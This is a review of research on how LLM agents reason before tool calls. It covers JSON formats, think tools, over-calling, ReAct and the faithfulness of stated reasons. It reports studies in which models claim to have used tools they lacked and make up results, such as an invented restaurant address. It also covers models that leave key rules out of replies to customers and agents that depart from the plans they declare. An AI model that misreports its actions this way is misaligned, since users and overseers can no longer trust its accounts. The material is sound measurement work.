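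When the baseline inputs won, the function was typically simple and had a single parameter. Wei and colleagues suggest that extra reasoning added needless complexity in these cases. A web search often takes only a query, so it may benefit less from the extra reasoning than a function with many related inputs.

### Whether strict formats harm reasoning

A required format could cancel the benefit of a thought field if it makes the model reason worse. Researchers have debated since 2024 whether it does, and much of the debate concerns *constrained decoding*, in which software blocks any token that would break the format.

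#### The original claim and the replies

Tam and colleagues concluded that format restrictions reduce reasoning ability and that stricter ones generally do more harm. One of the largest drops was for Claude 3 Haiku on grade-school math. It scored 86.5 percent in free text and 87.0 percent when the prompt only asked for JSON, but 23.4 percent when the prompt specified the fields. Tam and colleagues also report that about 60 percent of this model's JSON responses on the task had parsing errors, so much of the drop may reflect broken formatting rather than poor reasoning. On classification tasks, JSON mode often did as well as free text or better.

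In *Say What You Mean*, Kurt replied for .txt, which sells structured-output software. He found that a prompt behind one of the worst results told the model to use "the tool" but didn't name a tool, mention JSON or list the required fields. He wrote a new prompt with the fields and a worked example, then ran the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 with and without constrained decoding. On the last-letter puzzles, the model scored 77 percent with constrained decoding and 73 percent without. Its scores on the other two tasks were also higher with constrained decoding, by 1 and 3 points.

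The last-letter test had 150 questions, so the difference is about six answers, too few to show that constrained decoding helps. But it casts doubt on the original result, in which the same model scored below 10 percent in JSON mode.

In Castillo's tests, Gemini did about as well when the prompt asked for JSON as it did in free text. But with an enforced schema, even after Castillo had corrected the order of the fields, it scored 86.2 percent on a task about tracking shuffled objects, compared with 97.2 percent in free text.

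#### Asking for a format and enforcing it

*The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) separated the effect of asking for a format from the effect of enforcing it. It tested ten models on math, science, logic and writing, using JSON and three other formats. For the six open models, asking for a format lowered accuracy on the reasoning tasks by an average of 3.9 points, while enforcing it with constrained decoding accounted for only 1.6 points.

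Three of the four closed models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano, scored no lower on average when the prompt asked for a format. But GPT-5.4 nano's scores fell sharply when the software enforced some formats other than JSON. With XML, for example, its math score fell by 59 points because it often wrote a placeholder instead of the answer.

For the open models, 71 percent of formatted responses were shorter than the free-text response to the same question. A correct answer was most likely to become wrong when the format made the response much shorter or much longer. Part of the harm may therefore come from the model writing out less of its reasoning.

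Two remedies recovered most of the loss. One was to let the model answer freely and then convert the answer to the required format in a second call, which roughly doubled the tokens. The other was to turn on the model's hidden reasoning, which gave larger average gains but significantly lowered accuracy in 11 of 72 comparisons, compared with two for the second call.

#### Short and long schemas

Fan (2026), in *Capacity, Not Format*, tested how much schema size matters. Four models attempted 100 hard math problems in free text and with four JSON schemas. The shortest schema had room only for the answer. The next had one reasoning field, like a thought field, and the longest had fields for an analysis of the problem, a list of known values and a check of each step.

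| Model | Free text | Answer only | One reasoning field | Separate steps | Long schema |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92.3% | 91.7% | 95.7% | 93.7% | 93.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 86.0% | 89.7% | 90.3% | 86.0% | 55.3% |
| GPT-4o | 56.3% | 17.0% | 58.7% | 54.3% | 42.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 59.0% | 53.7% | 58.3% | 47.1% | 36.3% |

No model did noticeably worse with one reasoning field than in free text. GPT-4o's score fell to 17.0 percent when the model had no place to reason and returned to its usual level when it had one. The long schema, which required far more reasoning text, lowered the scores of three of the four models.

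Fan measured 55.3 percent for Haiku, while Lee and colleagues found no loss for the same model. Most of the difference comes from Fan's limit of 2,048 tokens per response. In a related test, 49 percent of Haiku's responses with the long schema reached this limit. When Fan raised it to 8,192 tokens, Haiku's score rose from 52.5 to 84.0 percent, close to its 88.7 percent in free text. The higher limit barely helped GPT-4o-mini, so the long schema must have hurt that model in another way.

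The figure for Sonnet with the long schema is less certain than the others. When Fan repeated the test later, Sonnet scored 60 and 63 percent instead of 93. Fan suspects the provider changed something, since Sonnet's other scores stayed the same.

#### Why blocking tokens can help

Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, proved that constrained decoding can't make a correct answer less likely under certain conditions. The prompt and the reasoning before the answer must be the same with and without it, and the correct answer must fit the format. Then:

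*P*(correct, with blocking) = *P*(correct, without blocking) ÷ (*Z*₁ × *Z*₂ × … × *Z*ₜ)

Each *Z* is the share of probability on permitted tokens at one step of writing the correct answer. No share can exceed 1, so dividing the answer's probability by these shares can't lower it. Suppose a model has a 60 percent chance of writing the correct answer, and at one step it puts 10 percent of its probability on tokens that would break the format. Blocking those tokens raises the chance of a correct answer to 0.60 ÷ 0.90, or about 67 percent.

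The proof counts a correct answer in the wrong format as wrong. *JSONSchemaBench* (2025) gives a hypothetical example in which a model is about to write "89,000", but the format doesn't allow commas. Blocking the comma might lead the model to write "890000" instead. A person would have accepted "89,000", so for that reader, blocking the comma turned a correct answer into a wrong one. Software that accepts only digits would have rejected "89,000" anyway. Software usually reads an agent's output, so the proof's stricter standard often applies.

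Nguyen and colleagues tested eleven open models and found that constrained decoding matched or beat unconstrained decoding when the prompt and format were the same. But the proof doesn't cover a model that writes its reasoning inside the JSON, because the format may change the reasoning itself. On the last-letter puzzles, the 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 scored 77.0 percent when it reasoned inside JSON and 89.9 percent when it reasoned freely and a second model extracted the answer. The 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 did better inside JSON, scoring 78.4 percent compared with 72.4 percent when it reasoned freely.

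The 2026 studies are mostly consistent with each other. Blocking invalid tokens does little harm when the format suits the task and the model has been told what the format is. Putting the reasoning inside the format can make open models perform worse, and long schemas can do the same to some closed models.

Much of this evidence comes from math and letter puzzles, which require more reasoning than many tool calls. *When JSON Is Not Enough* (2026) tested an agent that takes food orders and found that enforcing a JSON schema changed accuracy by −1.7 to +4.3 points across four models. The only statistically significant change was a 2-point gain for Gemma 2, which got every order wrong without the schema. Lee and colleagues also warn against applying their results to function calls and code, where the format helps determine whether the output is correct.

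### Reasoning before a tool call

In Fan's study, GPT-4o-mini solved 60 percent of the math problems in free text but only 10 percent when the software forced it to submit its answer through a function call. It wrote the function's inputs with no text before them. When the function call was optional, it made one for only 8 of 100 problems and scored 57 percent. GPT-4o wrote text alongside its call in 70 of 100 responses and did as well as in free text.

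If a model has no hidden scratchpad, forcing it to call a tool can therefore remove its chance to reason. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Are Tools All We Need?*, also found that the tool-calling format itself lowers accuracy. When questions contained distracting information, running the tools often didn't help enough to make up for this loss.

Letting the model write freely before the call avoids the problem, but the software has to accept the extra text. In *From Language to Action in Arabic*, Nacar, Alquffari and colleagues (2026) trained a 270-million-parameter model to write its reasoning before each call. Strict format checkers counted many of its outputs as failures because they allowed no text before the call. With a checker that allowed the reasoning, the model named the right function 99.2 percent of the time. That test had only 240 examples, and the researchers describe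 it as exploratory.

A model can also reason freely before switching to a strict format in the same response. Nguyen and colleagues tested a method that lets the model reason in ordinary text and enforces JSON only once it reaches its answer. This added fewer than 15 tokens per response and avoided a second call to the model. An agent could use the same method to reason freely, then write a thoughts-and-code record that includes a short thought field for the log.

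Requiring a reason can also change what the model decides. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) asked models to choose between risky options and to give no explanation, a one-sentence explanation or a mathematical one. The type of explanation affected many models' choices, although more than half of the models trained to reason changed little. So a developer who adds a thought field only to get a better log may also change how the agent behaves.

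## When requiring a reason makes tool use worse

Hugging Face and Wei et al. measured gains of a few percentage points from requiring a reason, but in other experiments asking for one caused much larger losses. One instruction to reason before acting cut a 70-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 83.1 to 47.9 percent, because the model wrote that it would call a tool and then never called it. Some failures like this come from the prompt, which a developer can change, and others come from the model's training.

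### Calls that a model announces but never makes

*LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduces When2Tool, a benchmark that tests whether models call tools only when they need them. Its 18 environments cover calculations, facts and procedures such as tracing a program by hand, each at three levels of difficulty. An easy task might be adding 20 and 20 or naming the capital of France, while a hard one might be multiplying two enormous numbers or giving a fact about an invented organization that no model can have read about. Without tools, six open models solved an average of 69.4 percent of the easy tasks and 15.5 percent of the hard ones.

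*Over-calling* means calling a tool for a task the model could have done correctly without it. With a neutral prompt, Llama-3.3-70B made 1,482 calls on 750 easy tasks, although it could solve about three quarters of them without tools. But a model may need a tool even for an easy task. The smallest model, Qwen3-1.7B, made 864 calls on the same tasks and could solve only 37 percent of them without tools.

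Sun and colleagues then added a *reason-then-act* instruction, which tells the model to reason about whether it needs a tool and then act on its own assessment. The table compares the neutral prompt with and without this instruction on 2,250 single-step tasks.

| Model | Accuracy, no reason | Accuracy, reason first | Calls, no reason | Calls, reason first |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 88.2% | 84.7% | 2,709 | 1,923 |
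| Qwen3-4B | 89.2% | 83.4% | 2,118 | 1,024 |
| Qwen3-14B | 93.7% | 92.0% | 2,211 | 1,589 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 79.5% | 31.2% | 3,708 | 2 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 83.1% | 47.9% | 4,377 | 0 |

The sixth model, Qwen3-32B, lost about one point. The Qwen models made far fewer calls and lost a little accuracy, but the two Llama models almost stopped using tools. They described the call they were about to make but never produced a valid one.

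Making the instruction stricter didn't help. When the prompt made tool use mandatory, Llama-3.3-70B still made no calls, and its accuracy fell to 42.4 percent. When the prompt forbade tools, it scored 54.8 percent, close to the 53.0 percent it had scored across the whole benchmark with no tools available. It probably did better under that prompt because it answered the question instead of announcing a call.

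Text before a call doesn't always prevent the call. In another test, the software wrote the first sentence of each response, which was either "I need to use a tool for this question" or a statement that the model could solve the task directly. Llama-3.3-70B then made about 2,900 calls and scored 88.3 percent, more than with the neutral prompt. Llama-3.1-8B scored only 69.7 percent, but recovered to 79.9 percent when the software also wrote the opening characters of the call, at a setting that favored calls. The difficulty therefore seems to be moving from free-form reasoning to a correctly formatted call.

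The same instruction can also help a weak model with longer tasks. On 450 tasks with three dependent steps each, telling Qwen3-1.7B to reason first raised its accuracy from 21.2 to 55.7 percent, even though it made less than a third as many tool calls. The Llama models again made almost no tool calls and lost accuracy.

### What each saved call costs

A prompt that reduces tool calls is useful only if the model drops the calls it didn't need. Sun and colleagues measure this by comparing each prompt with the neutral one:

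cost per saved call = accuracy lost, in percentage points ÷ calls saved per task

When Qwen3-14B was told to reason first and use tools sparingly, it lost 4.4 points on easy tasks and saved 0.67 calls per task, or 6.6 points lost per call saved. On hard tasks, it skipped some calls that it needed, losing 9.7 points and saving only 0.28 calls per task, or about 35 points lost per call saved.

The next table gives the average cost across all six models. The last row refers to a classifier that Sun and colleagues trained to predict when a model needs a tool.

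| Method | Easy | Medium | Hard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Told to use tools sparingly | 11.3 | 16.9 | 31.5 |
| Told to reason first and use tools sparingly | 8.8 | 19.1 | 34.7 |
| Classifier steers the response | 1.6 | 6.2 | 3.4 |

With reasoning, models lost fewer points per saved call on easy tasks but more on the others. The two Llama models heavily affect these averages, but the four Qwen models show the same gap between easy and hard tasks when they reason first, losing about 10 points per saved call on easy tasks and 32 on hard ones.

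The measure can also make a broken agent look efficient. When told to reason first and use tools sparingly, Llama-3.3-70B stopped calling tools altogether. Its cost on easy tasks was only 2.4 because it could do most of them without tools, but on hard tasks it lost 63.3 points.

Qwen3-14B provides the best evidence for the reasoning step. When told to use tools sparingly, it made about as many calls with the step (1,034) as without it (1,020), but its accuracy was 85.5 percent with the step and 77.3 percent without. The reasoning must have helped it choose which calls to drop. In the same comparison, Qwen3-4B was only about two percentage points more accurate with the step.

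### Predicting the need for a tool

Before a model writes its first word, it converts the prompt into long lists of numbers called hidden states. Sun and colleagues trained a *probe*, a simple classifier that uses these numbers to predict whether the model would fail the task without a tool. They trained one probe for each model on 900 tasks and tested it on the 2,250 single-step tasks.

Each probe's score is its AUROC, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen task that needs a tool above a randomly chosen one that doesn't. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The six probes scored between 0.89 and 0.96. The probes for the two Llama models scored 0.93 and 0.94, although both models had stopped calling tools when asked to reason.

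Sun and colleagues conclude that models already encode when they need a tool but fail to act on that information. The probe scores are weaker evidence for this than they seem, because hard tasks in this benchmark often look different from easy ones, and a probe could learn to recognize huge numbers or unfamiliar names instead. The researchers acknowledge that they haven't ruled this out. When they applied the probe for Qwen3-4B to six sets of ordinary factual questions without retraining it, its AUROC was 0.67 to 0.80, so part of the signal carries over to more realistic tasks.

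The software uses the probe to choose between the two opening sentences described above. At the middle setting, this reduced calls by 38 percent and lowered accuracy by 1.7 points on average. The accuracy average includes a 5.2-point gain for Llama-3.3-70B and a 9.8-point loss for Llama-3.1-8B, so a developer would have to check the effect on a particular model.

The probe requires access to the model's internals, which vendors of closed models don't provide. A simpler version asks the model whether it can solve the task without tools and uses the probability it assigns to "No". With Qwen3-4B making about 0.76 calls per task, this version reached 87.1 percent accuracy, compared with 90.4 percent for the probe.

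### More searches after reasoning

Web search is a common case of unnecessary tool use, since a model can answer many factual questions from memory. Sun and colleagues tested Qwen3-4B on 1,313 questions from six sets, including some questions that required several facts. Asking the model to reason first had halved its tool calls on their own benchmark, but it increased searches on all six of these sets. Each cell in the table gives the number of searches and the accuracy.

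| Question set | Neutral prompt | Reason first | Told that tools are mandatory |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NQ | 263 (44.8%) | 369 (42.0%) | 252 (44.8%) |
| TriviaQA | 344 (69.6%) | 444 (69.2%) | 289 (68.8%) |
| HotpotQA | 802 (26.0%) | 842 (23.6%) | 367 (26.0%) |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 670 (36.4%) | 785 (38.0%) | 312 (36.0%) |
| Bamboogle | 188 (25.4%) | 195 (27.0%) | 78 (30.2%) |
| MuSiQue | 829 (19.6%) | 899 (19.2%) | 362 (20.4%) |

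When the model had to give a reason first, it made 14 percent more searches in total. Accuracy fell on four datasets and rose on two, by no more than three points in each case, so the extra searches brought no clear benefit.

Strangely, the model searched least in this comparison when the prompt required it to use tools, making 46 percent fewer searches than with the neutral prompt at nearly the same accuracy. Sun and colleagues don't explain this. With the neutral prompt, the model averaged more than three searches per question on HotpotQA and MuSiQue, so much of its over-calling was probably repeated searches on questions it couldn't answer anyway. The mandatory prompt reduced the average to about 1.5 on both.

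Sun and colleagues report that probes trained on each question set cut searches by up to 56 percent without lowering accuracy. That figure is for 2WikiMultihopQA, where the one-line mandatory prompt cut searches nearly as much, by 53 percent. The probe's accuracy was 3.2 points higher than the prompt's, a difference of eight questions.

A prompt can't reliably stop searches either. Even when instructed not to use any tools, the model made 847 searches across the six sets.

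### Inventing a tool when none fits

An agent sometimes receives a request that none of its tools can handle. It should say so, but it may instead invent a tool or use an irrelevant one as if it were suitable. Researchers call this *tool hallucination*. In *The Reasoning Trap*, Yin, Sha and colleagues (2025) tested for it with 296 requests for which the model had no tools and 296 for which it had only an irrelevant one. In one test, they asked Qwen2.5-7B to find a restaurant's address with a tool it didn't have. The model replied that it had used the tool and gave the address as "123 Delicious St, Foodville, USA".

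In their main experiment, Yin and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train two copies of this model on practice tasks with tools. In this method, the model attempts each task several times, and the training favors the more successful attempts. One copy had to write out its thinking before each tool call, and the other called tools directly. The data and the other training settings were the same.

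| Version of Qwen2.5-7B | Hallucination, no tools | Hallucination, irrelevant tool | Reward on practice tasks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 34.8% | 54.7% | 0.22 |
| Trained without thinking | 41.4% | 63.6% | 0.28 |
| Trained with thinking | 90.2% | 100.0% | 0.45 |

Yin and colleagues attribute the difference to the thinking step, but the copy that had to think also learned much more from the training, judging by its reward. Each practice task came with the tools needed to solve it, so the model never earned a reward for pointing out that a tool was missing. A copy that learned these tasks better may have become more likely to assume that a suitable tool existed, whether or not it wrote out its thoughts. Comparing the two copies at the same reward would help separate these explanations.

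The training did more than make the model worse at following instructions. After training with thinking, its scores on two tests of that ability fell by only 2.6 and 1.4 points, and its score on a separate test of tool use rose from 13.6 to 23.5 percent. Hallucination also increased when Yin and colleagues trained the model only on math problems, which involved no tools.

Adding a thought field to a prompt doesn't retrain the model, so these results don't show what adding one would do. Qwen3 models offer a closer comparison because users can turn their built-in thinking mode on or off without changing the model.

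| Model | No tools: thinking off | No tools: thinking on | Irrelevant tool: thinking off | Irrelevant tool: thinking on |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-8B | 4.1% | 5.4% | 36.2% | 56.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 5.1% | 8.8% | 46.6% | 50.7% |

All four rates rose, but three of the increases amount to 12 or fewer requests out of 296 and could be chance. The exception is the 20.6-point rise for Qwen3-8B with an irrelevant tool. In that test, the prompt for reasoning models also included an instruction to think before calling functions, which the prompt for other models left out. The rise may therefore reflect the prompt as well as the thinking mode.

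Models that companies trained to reason also hallucinated more than their ordinary counterparts. When no tools were available, the hallucination rate was 4.4 percent for the thinking version of Kimi K2 and 1.0 percent for the ordinary one. For a small Qwen3 model, the rates were 29.4 and 3.4 percent. The models in each pair also differ in their training, so, as in the main experiment, the gap can't be attributed to thinking alone.

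Telling the model not to use tools that the prompt hadn't provided made little difference. For the copy trained with thinking, it lowered the hallucination rate without tools from 90.2 to 87.5 percent. Further training on pairs of good and bad responses lowered the rate to 55.8 percent, but also lowered the reward on the practice tasks from 0.45 to 0.34.

With code actions, a call to an invented function would at least crash the program. That wouldn't help in the restaurant example, where the model made up the result in its reply and never ran anything.

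### Forced thinking in customer service

Anthropic introduced its think tool in March 2025. Willison (2025), in *The "think" tool*, gives a sample definition whose only required input is a string named `thought`.

Anthropic's *The "think" tool* (2025) reports tests with Claude 3.7 Sonnet on τ-bench, in which an agent must help simulated customers while following a company's policies. On airline tasks, the success rate was 57.0 percent with the tool and 37.0 percent without it. On retail tasks, the rates were 81.2 and 78.3 percent. A similar tool raised scores on software repairs by an average of 1.6 percent.

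The airline result comes from combining the think tool with a tailored prompt that gave Claude examples of how to reason about customers' requests. The tool alone improved on the baseline by much less and did about as well as Claude's built-in extended thinking. Most of the 20-point gain may therefore come from the examples, which might have helped even without the tool.

In *Thinking Is Not Telling*, Li, Oh and colleagues (2026) required five other models to use a think tool before every step. They used the retail and airline tasks from τ-bench and a set of phone tasks from another benchmark, and ran each task three times. The table shows the success rates without and with forced thinking.

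| Model | Retail | Airline | Phone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 64.1% → 59.7% | 43.3% → 35.3% | 39.3% → 41.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 73.3% → 65.5% | 44.0% → 52.0% | 46.7% → 45.2% |
| GPT-5 | 74.8% → 69.6% | 50.7% → 42.0% | 24.9% → 28.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 71.0% → 63.5% | 50.0% → 49.3% | 41.5% → 41.8% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 63.8% → 66.7% | 45.3% → 40.7% | 38.1% → 37.1% |

Forced thinking lowered the success rate in 10 of the 15 comparisons and raised it in 5. The average change was −4.4 points on retail tasks, −2.8 on airline tasks and +0.8 on phone tasks. Some individual changes may be noise, but the results give no reason to expect an improvement.

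These findings don't directly contradict Anthropic's. Claude could decide when to use the tool and had a tailored prompt for the airline tasks, while the other models had to think before every step. Anthropic recommends the tool for long sequences of decisions and for work with complicated policies. It found no improvement when a task needed only one call or several parallel calls, or when Claude had few constraints to follow.

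#### Information that never reaches the user

Li and colleagues suggest that forced thinking can hurt because an agent may work through a problem in thoughts the user doesn't see, then leave something important out of its reply. In their example, a customer wants to cancel a garden hose that is part of a larger order, but the system can only cancel whole orders. Without the think tool, the agent explained this and the customer kept the order. With the tool, the agent didn't mention the rule, and the customer confirmed the cancellation.

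The agent's private thought in this example also omits the rule, covering only the items and details the agent needs to confirm. The example therefore shows that the reply lacked important information, but not that the agent had considered the rule and left it out.

To test the explanation more broadly, Li and colleagues matched each of 214 failed runs with forced thinking to a successful run of the same task. They rewrote the last message in which the agent asked the user for a decision before changing any data, then let the conversation continue from there.

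| What they added to the message | Agent's first change to data became correct | Whole task succeeded |
| --- | --- | --- |
| More words, but no missing information | 6.1% | 19.0% |
| Content of the agent's private thought | 6.5% | 15.4% |
| Missing information from a successful run without thinking | 11.7% | 20.3% |
| Information from the thoughts in a successful run with thinking | 16.4% | 25.6% |

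Adding the missing information from a run without thinking nearly doubled the share of corrected first changes compared with adding only words, but almost the same share of tasks succeeded. With only words added, 19 percent of the failed tasks succeeded, perhaps because continuing a failed conversation gives the agent another chance. Missing information seems to explain some failures, but many runs went wrong for other reasons. Revealing the agent's own thoughts helped no more than adding words, so showing a user the contents of a thought field probably wouldn't fix the problem.

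Li and colleagues also wrote a prompt that tells the agent to explain the relevant facts, rules, options and consequences before asking the user to decide. With forced thinking, the prompt raised GPT-4o's combined success rate on retail and airline tasks from 52.3 to 57.6 percent, and DeepSeek-V3.1's from 59.2 to 62.6 percent. With the prompt but no think tool, the models scored 60.6 and 64.9 percent. For these two models, removing the think tool worked better than keeping it and adding the prompt.

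### The earlier evidence from ReAct

In 2022, Yao and colleagues used Google's 540-billion-parameter PaLM model to compare ReAct prompts with prompts that had the same examples and actions but no thoughts.

| Task | Without thoughts | With thoughts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Questions that need several facts (HotpotQA) | 25.7% | 27.4% |
| Checking factual claims (FEVER) | 58.9% | 60.9% |
| Household text game (ALFWorld), best of six prompts | 45% | 71% |
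| Online shopping (WebShop) | 30.1% | 40.0% |

The gains were small on the two tasks that involved searching Wikipedia and much larger on the other two. In the household game, an agent might have to find a spray bottle in one of dozens of places and put it somewhere else. Without thoughts, the model tended to lose track of what it had done or fail to break the goal into parts. The model wrote thoughts only occasionally in this game, because it could decide when to do so.

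The benefit of ReAct depended on the model. On HotpotQA, versions of PaLM with 8 and 62 billion parameters did worse with ReAct prompts than with any of the three alternatives, including answering from memory. After training on 3,000 successful examples, both models did best with ReAct. The larger model also sometimes got stuck repeating the same thoughts and actions.

In *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models*, Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati (2024) questioned whether the thoughts caused the improvement. Using the same household game, they changed the examples in the prompt. One version moved all the thoughts to the beginning, another replaced them with placebo text unrelated to the task, and a third used examples of a different type of household task.

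| Model | Original examples | Thoughts at the beginning | Placebo thoughts | Examples of another task |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 27.6% | 46.6% | 30.0% | 1.6% |
| GPT-3.5 Instruct | 44.7% | 61.9% | 41.0% | 5.2% |
| GPT-4 | 23.3% | 43.3% | 36.6% | 0.0% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 56.6% | 50.0% | 30.0% | 6.6% |

For the three GPT models, placebo thoughts worked about as well as real ones or better, and putting all the thoughts first worked better still. Verma and colleagues conclude that the content of the thoughts matters little and that success depends on how closely the examples resemble the task. The second conclusion is well supported, since every model almost always failed when the examples came from another type of task.

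The first conclusion doesn't fit Claude 3 Opus, which had the highest score with the original examples but whose success rate fell by almost half with placebo thoughts. That drop of about 16 games out of 60 is too large to dismiss as chance. Yao and colleagues had also found that content mattered. When they limited the thoughts to the state of the game and what remained to be done, PaLM's best score fell from 71 to 53 percent.

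Verma and colleagues also found that models often failed to act on what they had written. GPT-3.5 Instruct followed a thought with an invalid action 40 percent of the time, and GPT-3.5 Turbo did so 80 percent of the time. The Llama models that announced calls without making them failed in a similar way two years later.

### Where these results apply

The experiments required a reason in different ways, and each covered a limited range of models and tasks.

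| Source | How the model came to give a reason | Models | Tasks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sun and colleagues | Instruction to reason before acting | Six Qwen3 and Llama models | Short tasks with exact answers; factual questions for one model |
| Yin and colleagues | Training, or a built-in thinking mode | Mostly open models, from 4 billion to 1 trillion parameters | Single requests without a suitable tool |
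| Li and colleagues | Think tool before every step | GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.1, gpt-oss-120b | Simulated customer service |
| Anthropic | Optional think tool | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Simulated customer service; software repairs |
| Yao and colleagues | Thoughts in the prompt's examples | PaLM | Factual questions, a household game, shopping |
| Verma and colleagues | Thoughts in the prompt's examples | GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus | A household game |

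None of these models came out in 2026, and none of the experiments had a model call its tools from a program. An agent that writes code gives one reason for a whole program, so thinking before every step might reduce its performance less. But if it says it will write a program and never does, it makes none of the calls that program would have included.

OpenAI's *Reasoning best practices* says that telling a reasoning model to "explain your reasoning" is unnecessary, because it already reasons internally, and that telling it to think step by step can sometimes make it do worse. The guide also recommends passing a model's earlier reasoning back to it after a function call, so that it doesn't have to restart its reasoning. The guide uses o3 and o4-mini as its examples, and OpenAI now files it under its legacy products, so it isn't specific advice for the GPT-6 models.

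Anthropic updated its think-tool post in December 2025 to recommend extended thinking over a separate think tool in most cases, because extended thinking has improved and offers similar benefits with better integration and performance.

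## What a stated reason shows about a tool call

Developers often ask an agent to state a reason for each tool call. If the agent does something odd, they can then find a sentence in the log that seems to explain it. Some developers also want to use the reason to check a call before it runs. Whether the reason is useful for either purpose depends on what the reader wants to know.

| Question | What the reader has to compare |
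| --- | --- |
| Does the reason match the call? | The reason and the call |
| Does the reason reflect what caused the call? | The reason and the process in the model that produced the call |
| Does the evidence support the call? | The call and everything the model had seen before making it |
| Is the call permitted? | The call and the rules on what the agent may do |

The questions about evidence and permission don't involve the reason at all, so even a completely accurate reason leaves them open.

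In the Harrow Street example, the city council credited the winning design to Ana Petrov, while a newspaper mentioned "the café beside the footbridge, designed by Tom Reed". Suppose the model reads both snippets and writes:

```json
{"thoughts": "Tom Reed designed the footbridge, so I need to find his degree.",
 "code": "print(web_search(\"Tom Reed university degree\"))"}
```

The reason matches the call exactly, and nothing forbids a web search. But the evidence doesn't support the call, because the newspaper credits Reed with the café while the council names Petrov. We can't tell from the log what caused the call. The reason came first, so it probably influenced the query, but nothing shows why the model chose Reed over Petrov.

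### Whether the reason matches the call

To check whether a stated reason matches a call, a reader needs to know how the two can differ. *When Agents Look the Same* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides a list of differences, developed to detect models trained on another model's output. In that paper, a language model compares the call an agent announces with the call it makes. The table applies the paper's labels to an agent that writes, "I'll search for Ana Petrov's degree."

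| Label | What the agent does next |
| --- | --- |
| Consistent | Searches for Petrov's degree |
| Tool mismatch | Fetches the council's page instead of searching |
| Parameter mismatch | Searches for Reed's degree |
| Omission | Makes no call |

A fifth label, hallucinated action, covers a call that the agent never announced and that nothing earlier in the conversation explains. An agent may think in several steps before it acts, so to prevent false alarms, the judge is told to count a call as omitted only if it never happens during that turn.

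The study covered 18 models on 150 customer-service tasks, but it used the labels to score how closely each model resembled Claude Sonnet 4.5. Two models that both skip announced calls would count as very similar. The scores therefore don't show how often any model's calls depart from its reasons, so the scheme is more useful as a checklist.

*Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (Oota, Herrera and colleagues, 2026) measures how often agents depart from what they announce, for whole plans rather than single calls. Three open models first chose a type of plan and wrote out its steps. They then worked on the task in an ordinary ReAct loop, with the plan in their context. A rule-based program matched the steps to the agent's actions. It counted a plan as kept only if every step it could score appeared in the declared order, though the agent could take extra actions in between.

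| Tasks | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Qwen3.6-35B | Gemma-4-26B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Household game (ALFWorld) | 27.4% | 23.7% | 21.5% |
| Websites (Mind2Web) | 44.6% | 36.1% | 28.2% |
| Software repairs (SWE-bench Verified) | 25.4% | 23.5% | 12.1% |
| Websites (WebArena) | 67.9% | 42.2% | 61.4% |

Oota and colleagues summarize the first three rows as 22 to 45 percent, which leaves out Gemma's 12.1 percent on software repairs. They attribute the higher rates on WebArena to plans averaging fewer than four steps, but their table gives averages of 5.1 to 6.7, so the difference remains unexplained.

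Agents kept long plans less often than short ones. In the household game, they kept 37 to 50 percent of plans with four or five steps, 5 to 21 percent of those with six or seven, and almost none of the longer ones. Some decline is inevitable when one missed step counts as a failure. But an agent that completed each step 85 percent of the time would keep 44 percent of five-step plans and 32 percent of seven-step plans, a smaller decline than the one in the game.

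Departing from a plan isn't necessarily a mistake, since new information may make a step pointless. People also find it hard to judge whether an agent followed its plan. When two annotators reviewed 100 runs of the household game, their agreement was only 0.35, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The program's agreement with each annotator was similar, at 0.31 and 0.34.

Keeping to the plan didn't always help much. When software forced the agent to carry out a fixed plan in a household game, Gemma's success rate rose from 15.3 to 51.5 percent and DeepSeek's from 48.0 to 55.6 percent, but Qwen's rose only from 54.0 to 55.0 percent.

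When a model acts by writing code, the interpreter runs the lines as written, so the agent can't depart from the program partway through. The program can still differ from the reason stated above it, and one reason may cover every call in a loop.

A call can also change after the model writes it. *Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended?* (2026) examines the software between the model and the tool, where each program writes out the call for the next one to parse. A change is silent if the result contains no sign of an error. For example, if a search for "bridges under $5 million" passes through a Unix shell in double quotes, the shell treats `$5` as a variable and normally deletes it. The stated reason would still match the logged call, but the tool would have received a different query. Catching this requires logging the call as the tool received it.

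### Whether the reason reflects what caused the call

Researchers call a rationale *faithful* to the degree that it reflects what produced the action. A faithful reason for the Reed search would include whatever led the model to choose Reed. Faithfulness is much harder to check than a match, because the cause lies inside the model.

#### Stated need, internal signals and behavior

*Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* (Cheng, Fan and colleagues, 2026) compared when four small open models needed a tool with when they used one. The models had a calculator for 4,000 arithmetic problems and a search tool for 817 factual questions from the TruthfulQA benchmark. A model counted as needing the tool for a question if it gave a wrong answer at least once in ten attempts without it.

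By this standard, the models made the wrong decision on 26.5 to 54.0 percent of the arithmetic problems and 30.8 to 41.8 percent of the factual questions. Qwen3-8B used the calculator unnecessarily on 38.2 percent of the arithmetic problems, while Llama-3.2-3B needed it but didn't use it on 39.0 percent. Under this strict standard, a model that is right nine times out of ten without the tool still counts as needing it, so some of the missed calls may have done no harm.

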